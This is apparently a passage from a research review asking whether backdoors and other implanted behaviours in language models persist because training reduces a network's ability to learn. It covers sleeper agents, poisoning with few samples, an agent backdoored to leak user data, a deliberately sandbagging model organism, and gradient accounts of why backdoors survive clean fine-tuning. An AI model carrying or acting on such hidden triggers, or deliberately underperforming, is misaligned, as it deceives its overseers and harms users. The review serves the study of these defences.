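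Some of the measurements fit this explanation. Trying a problem several times instead of once improved results by 15.3 percentage points for the 2-pass model and 11.2 for the 32-pass model, so the 32-pass model's answers were less varied. But a shortage of useful comparisons should produce small gradients, and the 32-pass model had larger gradients throughout RL, even though its weights moved less.

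Under Adam, a weight can have large gradients and still move little, because the step size depends on how consistently the gradient points the same way. A weight whose gradient alternates between +10 and −10 hardly moves, while a weight with a steady gradient of 1 moves a full step each time. Liu and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that over-training had left the model in a sharp region of the loss surface. They inferred this sharpness from a small set of weights that had moved very far from their original values, without measuring the curvature.

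The results of their second experiment were less clear. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, on customer-service tasks that required tools. After RL, the over-trained version scored 70.3 on the retail tasks it had trained for, while the moderately trained one scored 78.3. On airline tasks, the over-trained version scored higher, 19.9 to 16.1.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, found a similar limit in a card game where the player has to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during SFT, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy under the changed rule peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end, and RL brought it back to 15.4%. When SFT continued to the point of severe over-training, RL could recover only part of the loss, though the researchers said they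 were still running experiments to support this claim. These results concern regaining an ability the model once had, which may be easier than learning a new one.

### Repairing an over-trained model

Liu and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage before starting RL. Their method, which they call Rejuvenation, first averages the over-trained model with the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fuse}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{over}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

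With the default $\alpha = 0.5$, this halves every change that fine-tuning made. The second stage finds the tokens on which fine-tuning had sharpened the model's predictions most. For each of these, it ranks the network's neurons by how strongly they push the model towards that token, and resets the top 1% to their base-model values. The whole procedure took about three minutes on one processor.

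The repair lowered the model's score before RL from 10.0 to 5.4, but after RL the repaired model reached 17.5, well above the unrepaired model's 14.9 and slightly above the 2-pass version's 17.0. The final scores are a fairer comparison than the 12.1-point gain, because part of that gain came from recovering what the repair had removed. Averaging alone reached 17.0, so resetting neurons added little.

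This is good evidence that the lost capacity for improvement was recoverable, at least for someone who still has the base model. It is weaker evidence about what had gone wrong, because averaging with the base model also cancels half of the fine-tuning. The same repair also raised the 2-pass version's final score, from 17.0 to 17.6. That improvement came entirely from the non-mathematical benchmarks, while the mathematics average fell from 20.0 to 18.9, so some of the benefit may come from keeping more of the base model's general knowledge.

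Another comparison in the paper bears on whether certainty is the cause. Liu and colleagues trained a third model for 32 passes with DFT, a modified loss that is meant to reduce overconfidence by weighting each token by the probability the model already gives it. This model improved by 6.7 points during RL, but it started from a lower score and finished at 15.2, barely better than the ordinary over-trained model.

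### Longer pretraining and sensitivity to change

The other main evidence that training can go on for too long comes from pretraining. Springer and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B and found that, after instruction tuning, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed only as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. They tuned the learning rate separately for each version, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the result.

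They argue that pretraining makes a model increasingly sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this, they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise increased its error on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more pretraining still helps after the weights change. Later, the added sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and more pretraining makes the changed model worse.

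Springer and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple network with two linear layers, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of the $n$-th feature, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. Learning the feature removes an error of about $\sigma_n^2$ but gives the noise another way to do damage. When the network learns feature $n$, the error of its noisy copy changes by at least

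$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Suppose $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, so $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$. For a feature of strength 1, the expression is −0.5, so learning it can still help the noisy network. For a feature of strength 0.2, it is +0.06, so learning it makes the noisy network worse even though the clean network improves.

Other work supports the general finding but makes its cause less clear. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable during fine-tuning, in this case on mathematics problems, but that it made small image models more stable. Rofin and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which makes the model sharper. However, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. A difference in final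 learning rate therefore can't be the whole explanation, although lowering the rate may still be necessary for the effect.

How well a heavily trained model adapts also depends on how it is fine-tuned. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returned to OLMo-1B and replaced the sudden switch from pretraining to instruction tuning with a gradual one. This reduced the damage from long pretraining, as did mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data.

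There is also a limit of scale. Springer and colleagues found no such effect in OLMo's 7-billion-weight model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

### Rigid and fragile networks

Liu and colleagues describe a rigid network: RL produced large gradients, but the weights moved less than usual and the scores improved less. The network that Springer and colleagues describe is fragile, so a weight change of a given size does more damage. Both networks end up with worse scores after further training, and researchers have called both problems "loss of plasticity".

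An implanted behaviour should last in a rigid network, because later training changes little, but it should be easier to lose in a fragile one, because training aimed at something else would be more likely to disturb it. Greater sensitivity could therefore support the claim that heavy training harms later learning while undermining the idea that implants persist because of that harm. This is an inference, since Springer and colleagues measured damage to broad abilities acquired in pretraining, and a behaviour that depends on a trigger might respond differently.

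A network could also be both rigid, learning new tasks poorly, and fragile, easily losing its ability on old ones. OLMo-1B's declines on both new and old tasks are consistent with this. A single score after fine-tuning cannot distinguish the two problems.

The experiment that best isolates repetition found fragility. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each. Another saw 4,480 different solutions once, in the same number of updates. A third copy worked through the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different correct solution nearly every time. Sheikh then trained all three on everyday instructions that had nothing to do with mathematics. These are their accuracies on held-out problems, in per cent:

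| Training texts | Before instruction tuning | After one normal pass | After a harsher test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions, about 8 times each | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| Different solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Same problems, fresh solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

The harsher test used only 20 updates, but at three times the learning rate. It damaged only the copy that had seen the same texts repeatedly, so neither the amount of training nor the small number of problems was responsible. A version of that copy saved after about three passes through the texts was almost unharmed. The size of the damage varied widely between runs, and Sheikh makes a claim only about its direction.

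The lost ability was easy to restore. After the harsher test, one update on new mathematics problems brought the damaged copy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed nearly the whole gap. Training on the format of reasoning, with almost no mathematics, also worked. A network that could no longer learn would not have recovered like this. However, relearning an old skill is an easier test than learning a new one, and Sheikh used LoRA, which leaves the original weights intact.

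Sheikh also tested whether overconfidence caused the damage by training another copy, without repeating any texts, until it was three-quarters as overconfident as the damaged one. This copy survived both of Sheikh's harsh tests. Together with the weak result for DFT, this suggests that the certainty of a model's outputs may be more a symptom of heavy repetition than the cause of the harm. If so, the near-zero entropy of a typical implanted behaviour is less worrying than it looks. However, the repeated texts in this experiment taught the model nothing new. When Sheikh used a synthetic skill that the base model could not perform within a fixed length of output, the main harm from repetition was that the model learned less in the first place.

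### When plasticity loss sets in

None of these experiments shows how much training it takes for an ordinary language model to become slower at learning. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tried to measure this in their experiment rotating through eight languages. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, for up to 48 cycles. Each language's turn used 5 billion tokens and counted as one task. The Vietnamese probe also used 5 billion tokens, and they scored each model by the area under its error curve, so a model did better if its error fell sooner. They reset the optimiser before every task, so leftovers in Adam's running averages can't have caused the slowdown.

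At first, most of the models became better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because what they had learned from other languages carried over. The benefit was about 0.5% for the model with 53 million weights and a little over 1.5% for the largest. The paper defines the onset of plasticity loss as the point where this trend reversed, which came after 6 tasks in the two smallest models and after 118 in the largest.

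A model is therefore at its best at the onset of decline, and it can take a long time to lose what it gained. The model with 27 million weights reached this point after 16 tasks, or 80 billion tokens, and did not fall back to its first-cycle performance until about 320 billion tokens.

The eight turning points roughly follow a power law,

$$T = 0.000013 \times P^{0.8269},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks before the onset and $P$ is the number of weights, leaving out the table that turns tokens into vectors. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by about 77%, so larger models last longer, but not in proportion to their size. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is not far from the 2.5 trillion at which Springer and colleagues started to see problems in OLMo-1B. For 7 billion weights it gives about 9 trillion tokens, which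 is consistent with the absence of an effect at 3 trillion.

OLMo did not switch between languages, so the agreement could be a coincidence. To check whether the switching mattered, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together. These models also lost plasticity, so the loss evidently does not require abrupt changes of task. The model with 27 million weights did take longer to fall back to its starting level, at 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

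The usual warning signs did not track the decline in learning. In the model with 106 million weights, the average weight shrank between the 8th and 20th cycles while learning got worse. In the 53-million model, weights grew steadily over the first seven cycles while learning improved. Dormant units were no more reliable as a sign. They accumulated in both of these models, filling more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million model. But the 12-million model lost more plasticity than either, and its share of dormant units did not increase after the fifth cycle. The researchers also looked for attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pick out relevant earlier tokens) that had become too narrowly or too broadly focused, but these did not track the decline either. Finding out whether an implant has made a language model slower to learn therefore requires training the model on something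 new.

### How implants compare

The scaling law allows a rough comparison with real implants. For a model with 8 billion weights, it gives

$$T = 0.000013 \times (8 \times 10^9)^{0.8269} \approx 2{,}000 \text{ tasks},$$

or about 10 trillion tokens. The models in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which had 8 or 70 billion weights, acquired their implants from 37 to 181 million output tokens. Even the largest of these counts is less than 0.002% of 10 trillion, and less than 4% of a single task in the language experiment.

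The training also involved little repetition. One of the 70-billion-weight models trained for 2,940 steps of about 160 examples each. That comes to roughly 470,000 examples, which is also the number of distinct examples in its training data, so this model, like the others, made about one pass through its data.

These counts leave out the prompts, but only enormous prompts would change the conclusion. The extrapolation is a bigger problem, because a model with 8 billion weights is 25 times the size of the largest one in the language experiment. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted other curves to their eight data points. The estimated onset is about 14 trillion tokens with a straight line, but only 0.9 trillion with a logarithmic curve. Both curves predicted points left out of the fit less accurately than the power law did, but eight points are too few to establish which curve is right.

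This uncertainty does not change the conclusion, because even 0.9 trillion tokens is about 5,000 times as many as the largest implant used. The conclusion does not really depend on the extrapolation either, because the experiment's smallest model, with only 5 million weights, took 30 billion tokens to reach its turning point, more than 160 times as many as any of the implants used.

A more serious objection is that the two kinds of training may do different kinds of damage. The language experiment trained models from scratch on broad text, at learning rates of 0.001 to 0.003, whereas the implants came from fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour at 0.00002 or 0.00003. Narrow, repetitive fine-tuning can evidently harm later learning with far less data than pretraining would need. Liu and colleagues found such harm in a 4-billion-weight model after 32 passes over 100,000 examples, while the scaling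 law would put the onset for that model near 6 trillion tokens.

The base models may also have passed their turning point before the implants. Springer and colleagues give 15 trillion tokens as the pretraining budget of Llama-3-8B, and the replications used its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. If the successor had a similar budget, it was already well past the estimated turning point of 10 trillion. If such a model learned slowly after receiving an implant, an experimenter might blame the implant for an effect of pretraining. Comparing it with a copy of the same base model that had the same amount of other training, but no implant, would show whether that was the case.

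### Amount, repetition and the trigger

The replicated sleeper agents were trained on between 100,000 and about half a million examples, which is closer to Liu and colleagues' 2-pass model (200,000, counting repeats) than to their 32-pass model (3.2 million). The sleeper agents' learning rates were seven to ten times higher, so each example may have moved their weights further. But most of their training text was new each time, and Sheikh's models were unharmed under that condition.

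The implanted phrase is the exception, because it appeared in half of the examples, each time with a different prompt. None of these experiments covers a fixed response to constantly changing prompts, so it is unclear whether this counts as harmful repetition. If it does, the damage might be confined to the triggered behaviour, or it might spread to everything the model learns afterwards. The token counts don't clearly show that more training made the implants last, since the implant trained on the fewest tokens was the hardest to remove.

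Training towards a near-certain output can even help a network learn later. In the first experiment by Schulz, one copy of a small language model earned rewards for giving a particular pair of answers in the button game. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Across eight such pairs of copies, the first copies became almost completely predictable, giving the rewarded answers in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, against 634 for the twins. They then learned a new task faster than their twins in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points. They were faster even when the new task required the same answer twice, which had not been the target before. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the twins, so the training seems to have helped the predictable copies, while the lack of control over rewards did the twins little harm. However, the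 training lasted only 64 updates on a toy game, which is not heavy training.

The case that training harms later learning is therefore strongest for long, repetitive fine-tuning, which implants do not have to involve. None of these studies included a trigger, so they cannot show whether the trigger itself makes a difference. A test could follow the design of Schulz's second experiment, in which two copies trained on identical answers and received the same number of rewards, but differed in whether the rewards followed the answers. For implants, two copies would train on the same prompts and outputs, with the trigger appearing equally often in both but predicting the output in only one. The other copy's output would always remain uncertain, so a difference in later learning might come from certainty rather than the trigger. A third copy, trained equally hard towards an equally predictable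 output but without a trigger, would help separate the two effects.

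## The case that an implanted behaviour costs almost nothing

A conditional behaviour is a small thing for a large network to learn. If it takes up only a small part of the network, the rest should be able to learn as well as before, even when the behaviour is very hard to remove. Several teams have trained models further after implanting a behaviour, and some of these models improved at their ordinary tasks and kept the behaviour. One model lost most of its ability during implantation and never regained it, but it is unclear whether the implant caused the loss.

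### How little there is to learn

*Backdoor4Good* describes the ideal implant with a simple formula. If $f$ is the original model and $U$ is the new behaviour, the implanted model computes

$$f_{\text{implanted}}(x) = \begin{cases} U(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger,} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the trigger is absent, the model is trained to keep doing what it already does. If the model wrote the answers in these ordinary training examples itself, their gradients cancel out on average at the start of training, so they help keep its behaviour unchanged. Only the triggered examples teach it new behaviour, and their gradients shrink once the model has learned them.

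A fixed response also contains little information. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a response of 30 tokens takes about 510 bits. A model with 8 billion weights could store some 15 million such responses even if each weight held a single bit. This gives only a lower limit on the capacity a response uses, because gradient descent does not minimise the number of weights involved. But some defences prune neurons on the assumption that a backdoor sits in a few of them.

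Implanting a behaviour can also take little training. *Backdoor4Good* made four LoRA training passes over 200 examples with a trigger and 200 without, which took about two and a half minutes for Llama-3.1-8B. In two of the four models tested, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for a nearly perfect trigger rate. The over-trained model of Liu and colleagues saw 2,000 times as many examples, counting repeats, as the standard recipe here. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly grows with model size, and that accuracy on clean inputs did not suffer. The implant would then take up a smaller share of a larger model's training.

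The benchmark scores behind some of these claims are weaker evidence than they seem. One test in *Backdoor4Good* involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, and every implanted model scored 50%, the same as guessing. On a similar test with three possible answers, the scores ran from 36% to 56%. Models already near chance can't score much lower, so these tests would not detect most kinds of damage. A third test, on the sentiment of film reviews, had more room to show a difference. Qwen2.5-7B scored from 72% to 86% on it, depending on which behaviour it had received.

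Implants can also interfere with each other. When *Backdoor4Good* put four conditional behaviours into the same model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept all four, but Gemma-2-9B became much less reliable at one that it had learned well in isolation. The paper concludes that the behaviours share representational resources and may compete for them. If they do, implanting a behaviour has some downside, at least in Gemma-2-9B.

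### Same answers, different learning

The argument also has a gap, because even an implant that left every ordinary answer unchanged could alter how fast the network learns. For example, a network with two weights that outputs $w_1 w_2 x$ computes the same function with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 2 and 0.5. But a small step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. At the same learning rate, the second network initially learns about twice as fast.

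Schulz found a similar difference in language models. To find out why some copies in the button game later learned faster than their twins, Schulz built a linear approximation of each copy from its starting answers and its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small weight changes affect those answers. The approximation predicted leads of 3.08 to 5.39 percentage points on the four targets, and the actual leads were 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz gave both twins the same Jacobian but left their starting answers unchanged, the predicted lead almost disappeared.

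The advantage therefore lay in how training moved the answers, which no test of the answers themselves would show.

### Implanted models that kept improving

One way to test whether an implanted model can still learn is to train it on something useful. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a customer-service agent that leaked user data when a trigger appeared. The agent was given RL on 200 clean tasks, with a reward for completing each one. Its success rate on test tasks rose from 35.4% to 44.6% after one pass and stayed near 45% for two more. The trigger rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

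The sampling error on each success rate is just under 3 points, so the improvement is probably real. An agent can evidently keep a backdoor almost intact and still learn. But Boisvert and colleagues did not run the same RL on a clean agent, which might have improved more or faster.

Backdoored and clean agents had similar success rates after SFT. Any drop in success seemed to depend on how hard the trigger was to learn. When the trigger was a meaningless string, the agent needed far more poisoned data to learn the association. In one such case, adding that data cut success on web tasks from 21.6% to 11.4%, although an agent with a longer meaningless trigger still achieved 19.4% with the same share of poisoned data.

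Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran a closer control in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained clean and poisoned models of 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each. All the models then went through the same SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. One backdoor made the poisoned models reply in gibberish up to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they produced gibberish no more often than the clean models.

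Post-training evidently worked on both kinds of model, but counting gibberish detects only severe damage. These models also learned the backdoor alongside everything else, so the experiment could not have shown any problems that might arise from implanting a behaviour in a finished model.

### The coding-agent study

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, who followed backdoored coding agents through 3,000 updates of SFT and then 150 steps of RL. They started from models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion weights and made two backdoored variants of each, one of which they had trained to hold on to the backdoor more firmly. They measured ordinary ability on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems that an agent has to fix by editing code. All the figures are percentages, and the trigger rate is the one at the end of RL:

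| Variant | Trigger rate | Solved before implanting | After implanting | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, standard | 7 | 0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 3B, more persistent | 22 | 0 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 7B, standard | 20 | 0 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 7B, more persistent | 76 | 0 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 30B, standard | 8 | 33.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 30B, more persistent | 36 | 33.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

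The two 7B variants are the best evidence that making a backdoor persistent does little to impair later learning. One kept its backdoor almost four times as well as the other, yet both ended up solving 27 of the 300 problems. The more persistent variant improved more, because it started at 3 solved problems while the other started at 13. This larger gain may not mean much, because the extra training could have suppressed skills that were easy to recover.

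With only 300 problems, though, the scores are imprecise. The standard error of a 9% score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{300}} \approx 0.017,$$

or about 1.7 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them is roughly 4.6 points either way. One variant could really be solving half as many problems as the other, and this test might not show it. Both variants also carry a backdoor, so comparing them says nothing about a cost that they share.

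The 30B model is the main evidence against this view. It solved 101 problems before it received the backdoor and 20 afterwards, a fall far too large to be chance. It also did not recover, as the standard variant solved 16 problems after SFT and 14 after RL. This is what we would expect if the network had lost plasticity.

Poor results after training could also come from data that had nothing better to teach the network. All six variants finished between 4.7% and 9.0%, although the untouched models had ranged from 0% to 33.7%. The training may have pulled every model towards the same modest level of skill. It paired each triggered example with an ordinary one from an existing collection of coding-agent runs. The ordinary examples probably helped the small models, which had solved nothing before, learn to work as agents. For the 30B model, they may have replaced better habits with worse ones.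 If so, a clean 30B model trained on the same ordinary examples would also have declined.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the fall to inserting the backdoor, but the rest of the training that came with it could also have caused it. Their formal problem definition includes a clean model trained with the same SFT and RL, but neither the main results nor the appendices report its score.

At least one of the networks could still change a good deal. When the researchers continued SFT on the standard 7B variant with the same data, 3,100 more updates lowered its trigger rate only from 20% to 17%. When they took a version saved near the end of that run and trained it on unused data, 3,100 updates lowered the rate to 2%. They did not check whether the model's coding had suffered, and the new data consisted of failed attempts at the problems, so the data's novelty may not be the only reason for the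 difference.

### Damage from the training text

If it was the ordinary examples that harmed the 30B model, changing the text around a behaviour should let us install it with less damage. De la Fuente and Conmy did something close to this with Qwen3-32B. They implanted a philosophical outlook, centred on impermanence, that was meant to make the model less self-interested. The outlook had no trigger, so the results concern implanting in general rather than conditional behaviours. They measured the outlook by how often the model misbehaved in fictional scenarios, and general ability by GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

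Before training, Qwen scored about 70% on GPQA and misbehaved in 40% to 46% of the scenarios. Training on about 10,000 responses written by Claude Opus cut misbehaviour to 2% or 3%, but also lowered the GPQA score to 48%. When about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts were mixed in from the start, the GPQA score averaged 68.7% over three runs, close to the original, and misbehaviour remained low, at 4%.

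The effect of the added answers depended on who wrote them. In a single-run comparison, Qwen scored 71.7% on GPQA when the added answers were its own, but 38.9% when another Claude model had answered the same prompts. This fits the earlier point about gradients, since a model tends to change less when trained on its own answers than on someone else's. Some of the damage was also fairly superficial. In one run without the added answers, the model gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before training. It also did worse on the questions it finished, so missing answers explain only part of the damage.

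To test the effect of later harmless training, the researchers took two publicly released versions of the model with this outlook and trained them further on generic examples that Qwen had answered. GPQA scores recovered in both, but the outlook faded. At its worst point, the version that had received only SFT had lost 88% of the original reduction in misbehaviour. The other version, which had first trained on synthetic documents about the outlook, lost 39%. These figures come from one run per version, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact sizes.

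The recovery shows that the lost ability was easy to restore, as it was in Sheikh's models. The behaviour and the damage were probably separate changes to the network, because the mixed training produced the behaviour with very little of the damage. The recovery alone might have suggested a single change that later training undid.

### Model organisms with the same behaviour

Researchers usually judge a model organism by how often it shows the intended behaviour, but models that score the same on this measure can differ greatly in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two small models trained to hold the same false beliefs about baking, which both expressed about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself.

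The training method explained some of the differences. The team examined 80 released models that had been trained with SFT to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a test of conversation, these models averaged 85.7% of the original model's score. Retraining them with DPO to follow the same rules recovered much of the loss. DPO also preserved more medical accuracy than SFT did for all three biases in a separate set of models with biased medical reasoning.

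In one of the medical models, part of the weight change seems to have been unnecessary for the bias. The researchers gradually moved the model's weights back towards the original model's, much as Liu and colleagues did to repair over-training. The bias was as strong as before when the weights had moved a fifth of the way back, and became too weak to meet the researchers' standard only at two-fifths. Medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's as the weights moved back.

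Other model organisms vary just as widely. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes one that deliberately does badly at finding difficult security flaws and is designed to keep doing so under pressure. It still scores close to its base model on general tests of instruction-following, science, mathematics and coding. But *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned model organisms often contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. The original sleeper agents fell in between. Wang, Bau and Wallace report that the agents' scores on general benchmarks rose or fell by 1% to 6%.

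Implanting a behaviour can therefore reduce a model's current ability very little, but a careless recipe can reduce it a lot. We don't yet know whether the same recipes also affect later learning, because none of these studies trained the models with implanted behaviours on a new task and measured how long they took to learn it.

### The missing comparison

The missing experiment would start with four identical copies of one model. One would stay unchanged. The second would learn a conditional behaviour, and the third would train for just as long to show that behaviour on every input. The fourth would train on ordinary data. All four would then learn the same new probe tasks.

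| Comparison | What slower learning in the first copy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data against untouched | Any further training has a cost |
| Unconditional behaviour against ordinary data | Drilling a predictable response has a cost |
| Implanted behaviour against unconditional behaviour | The condition itself has a cost |

Comparing the implanted copy directly with the untouched one would measure the total loss of learning ability, which is what a developer would care about, but it would not identify the cause. Schulz's work shows why the unconditional copy matters. Some of Schulz's copies imitated the answers that other copies had learned to give, without receiving their rewards. They gained 3.35 points over the reference copies on the later task, against 3.81 for the copies they imitated. Practising a behaviour can therefore change how a model learns afterwards, even without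 the rewards that first produced that behaviour.

The three trained copies should use the same optimiser and the same number of tokens, and their weights should move equally far from where they started. These conditions conflict because training on the same number of tokens from different data rarely moves the weights equally far. Adjusting the learning rate would equalise the distances but change the optimiser's settings. A simpler solution is to save each copy at regular intervals and compare the copies twice, once at equal tokens and once at equal distance. If the implanted copy learned more slowly only in the comparison at equal tokens, the size of the weight change would be the likely reason.

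The unconditional copy is also hard to compare with the implanted copy because its training data contain no ordinary answers. If half of the implanted copy's examples are triggered, the unconditional copy is trained on the response twice as often over the same number of examples. Also testing the unconditional copy after half as much training would allow the two to be compared at equal numbers of response examples as well as equal total examples.

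Matching the copies by how often they show the behaviour would not be enough. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms using seven training methods. Within each family, most variants showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference model's. The team achieved this by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data for each method. That suited a study of how easily researchers can detect a behaviour, but a study of plasticity needs to keep both fixed.

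Before the probe tasks, every copy should get a fresh optimiser, as in Schulz's experiments. Schulz also rescaled the weights without changing any copy's answers, which removes differences like the one in the two-weight example. But an implant might slow learning by making the weights grow, and rescaling could hide that. It would be safer to run the probes with and without rescaling.

Counting solved problems is a poor way to measure the result. Each model would have to attempt about 2,900 problems, nearly ten times as many as SWE-bench Lite contains, to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the solve rate from 9% to 7% at the 5% significance level. Recording the learning curve on a probe task would take less compute and be more sensitive. Most probes should omit the trigger, but including it in one would show whether any slowdown is confined to inputs that set off the implanted behaviour.

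Each kind of copy also needs several independent runs, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance. To support the view that implants barely slow learning, the researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a slowdown would matter and then show that the real one is smaller, rather than just fail to find a difference.

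## Does an implanted behaviour persist because the network has stopped learning?

If an implanted behaviour survives later training because the network can no longer learn, the network should also do badly at the new task it is trained on. A first test therefore needs to measure, after that training, both whether the network learned the task and whether the trigger still produces the behaviour.

| | Behaviour survived | Behaviour disappeared |
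|---|---|---|
| New task learned | Later training left the behaviour alone | Later training overwrote or hid the behaviour |
| New task not learned | Lost plasticity is possible | Later training did damage without teaching the task |

The result points to lost plasticity only if the behaviour survives and the network also fails to learn the task. The training may have been too weak to teach any network, so a clean copy has to learn the task under the same conditions before we can attribute the failure to the implant. The test is also coarse, because a network that learned the task more slowly than a clean one would have lost some plasticity but still belong in the top row. That loss would be a poor explanation for the behaviour's survival, though, since the network evidently changed enough to learn the task.

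Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent belongs in the top-left cell because it got better at its job during RL and kept its backdoor. Cases like this need an explanation other than the network having stopped learning, and a simple one is that nothing in the new data bears on the behaviour.

### Why new training can miss an old behaviour

Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on the new data and $L_{\text{imp}}$ the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the implanted behaviour appears. Write $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{imp}}$ for their gradients. A step of size $h$ on the new data moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - h\,g_{\text{new}}$. For a small step, the two losses change by about

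$$\Delta L_{\text{new}} \approx -h\,\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{imp}} \approx -h\; g_{\text{imp}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The inner product $g_{\text{imp}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The new training weakens the behaviour if this sum is negative and strengthens it if the sum is positive. If the sum is close to zero, the behaviour stays as it is, however fast the network learns the new task. For example, if a network has two weights, with $g_{\text{new}} = (3, -0.1)$, $g_{\text{imp}} = (0, 2)$ and $h = 0.01$, one step lowers the loss on the new data by 0.09 but raises the implant's loss by only 0.002.

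The inner product can be close to zero because the two tasks rely on different weights, or because their effects on shared weights cancel out. It is also close to zero when the network has learned the implant so well that $g_{\text{imp}}$ has almost vanished. In that case, the implant's loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the total change in the weights and $H$ is the Hessian of $L_{\text{imp}}$. Later training can therefore still gradually remove the behaviour, but only by moving the weights a long way in directions that affect it.

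The speed at which $L_{\text{new}}$ falls can distinguish this gradient explanation from the plasticity explanation. It should fall more slowly than in a clean network if the network has lost plasticity, but just as fast if the gradients simply do not interact.

A model with two weights shows the gradient explanation in its purest form. Let

$$f = wx + vt,$$

where $x$ is the ordinary input and $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Start with $w = 1$ and $v = 5$, so the trigger adds 5 to the output. Now train the model to output $3x$ on data that never contain the trigger. With the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - 3x)^2$, the gradients are

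$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (f - 3x)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (f - 3x)\,t = 0.$$

If $x = 1$ and the step size is 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the gap between $w$ and 3, and $w$ reaches 2.99 after 50 steps. It would follow the same path in a clean model with $v = 0$. Because $v$ gets no gradient, it stays at 5. The implant persists even though the model has lost no plasticity.

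Weight decay shrinks $v$ even without a gradient, but very slowly. With a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00002, each step multiplies $v$ by $1 - 0.01 \times 0.00002$. After 10,000 steps it has shrunk by 0.2%, from 5 to 4.99, and halving it would take about 3.5 million steps. If the later training uses LoRA, the original weights are frozen and $v$ does not shrink at all.

Real networks have no weight reserved for the trigger. Even in the toy model, the output for $x = 1$ with the trigger present changes from 6 to 8 during the new training, because it also depends on $w$. If the implanted behaviour had been to output exactly 6, rather than to add 5, the new training would have destroyed it.

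### Measured gradients

Researchers who study attacks have long suspected that the relation between the two gradients matters. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that treats perpendicular gradients as a key characteristic of backdoors. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which concerns models that match images with text, derives an upper limit on a backdoor's loss after one training step on clean data. The limit depends on the angle between the gradients and on the learning rate. When the gradients point in similar directions and the learning rate is small enough, fine-tuning on clean data does not reduce the trigger rate.

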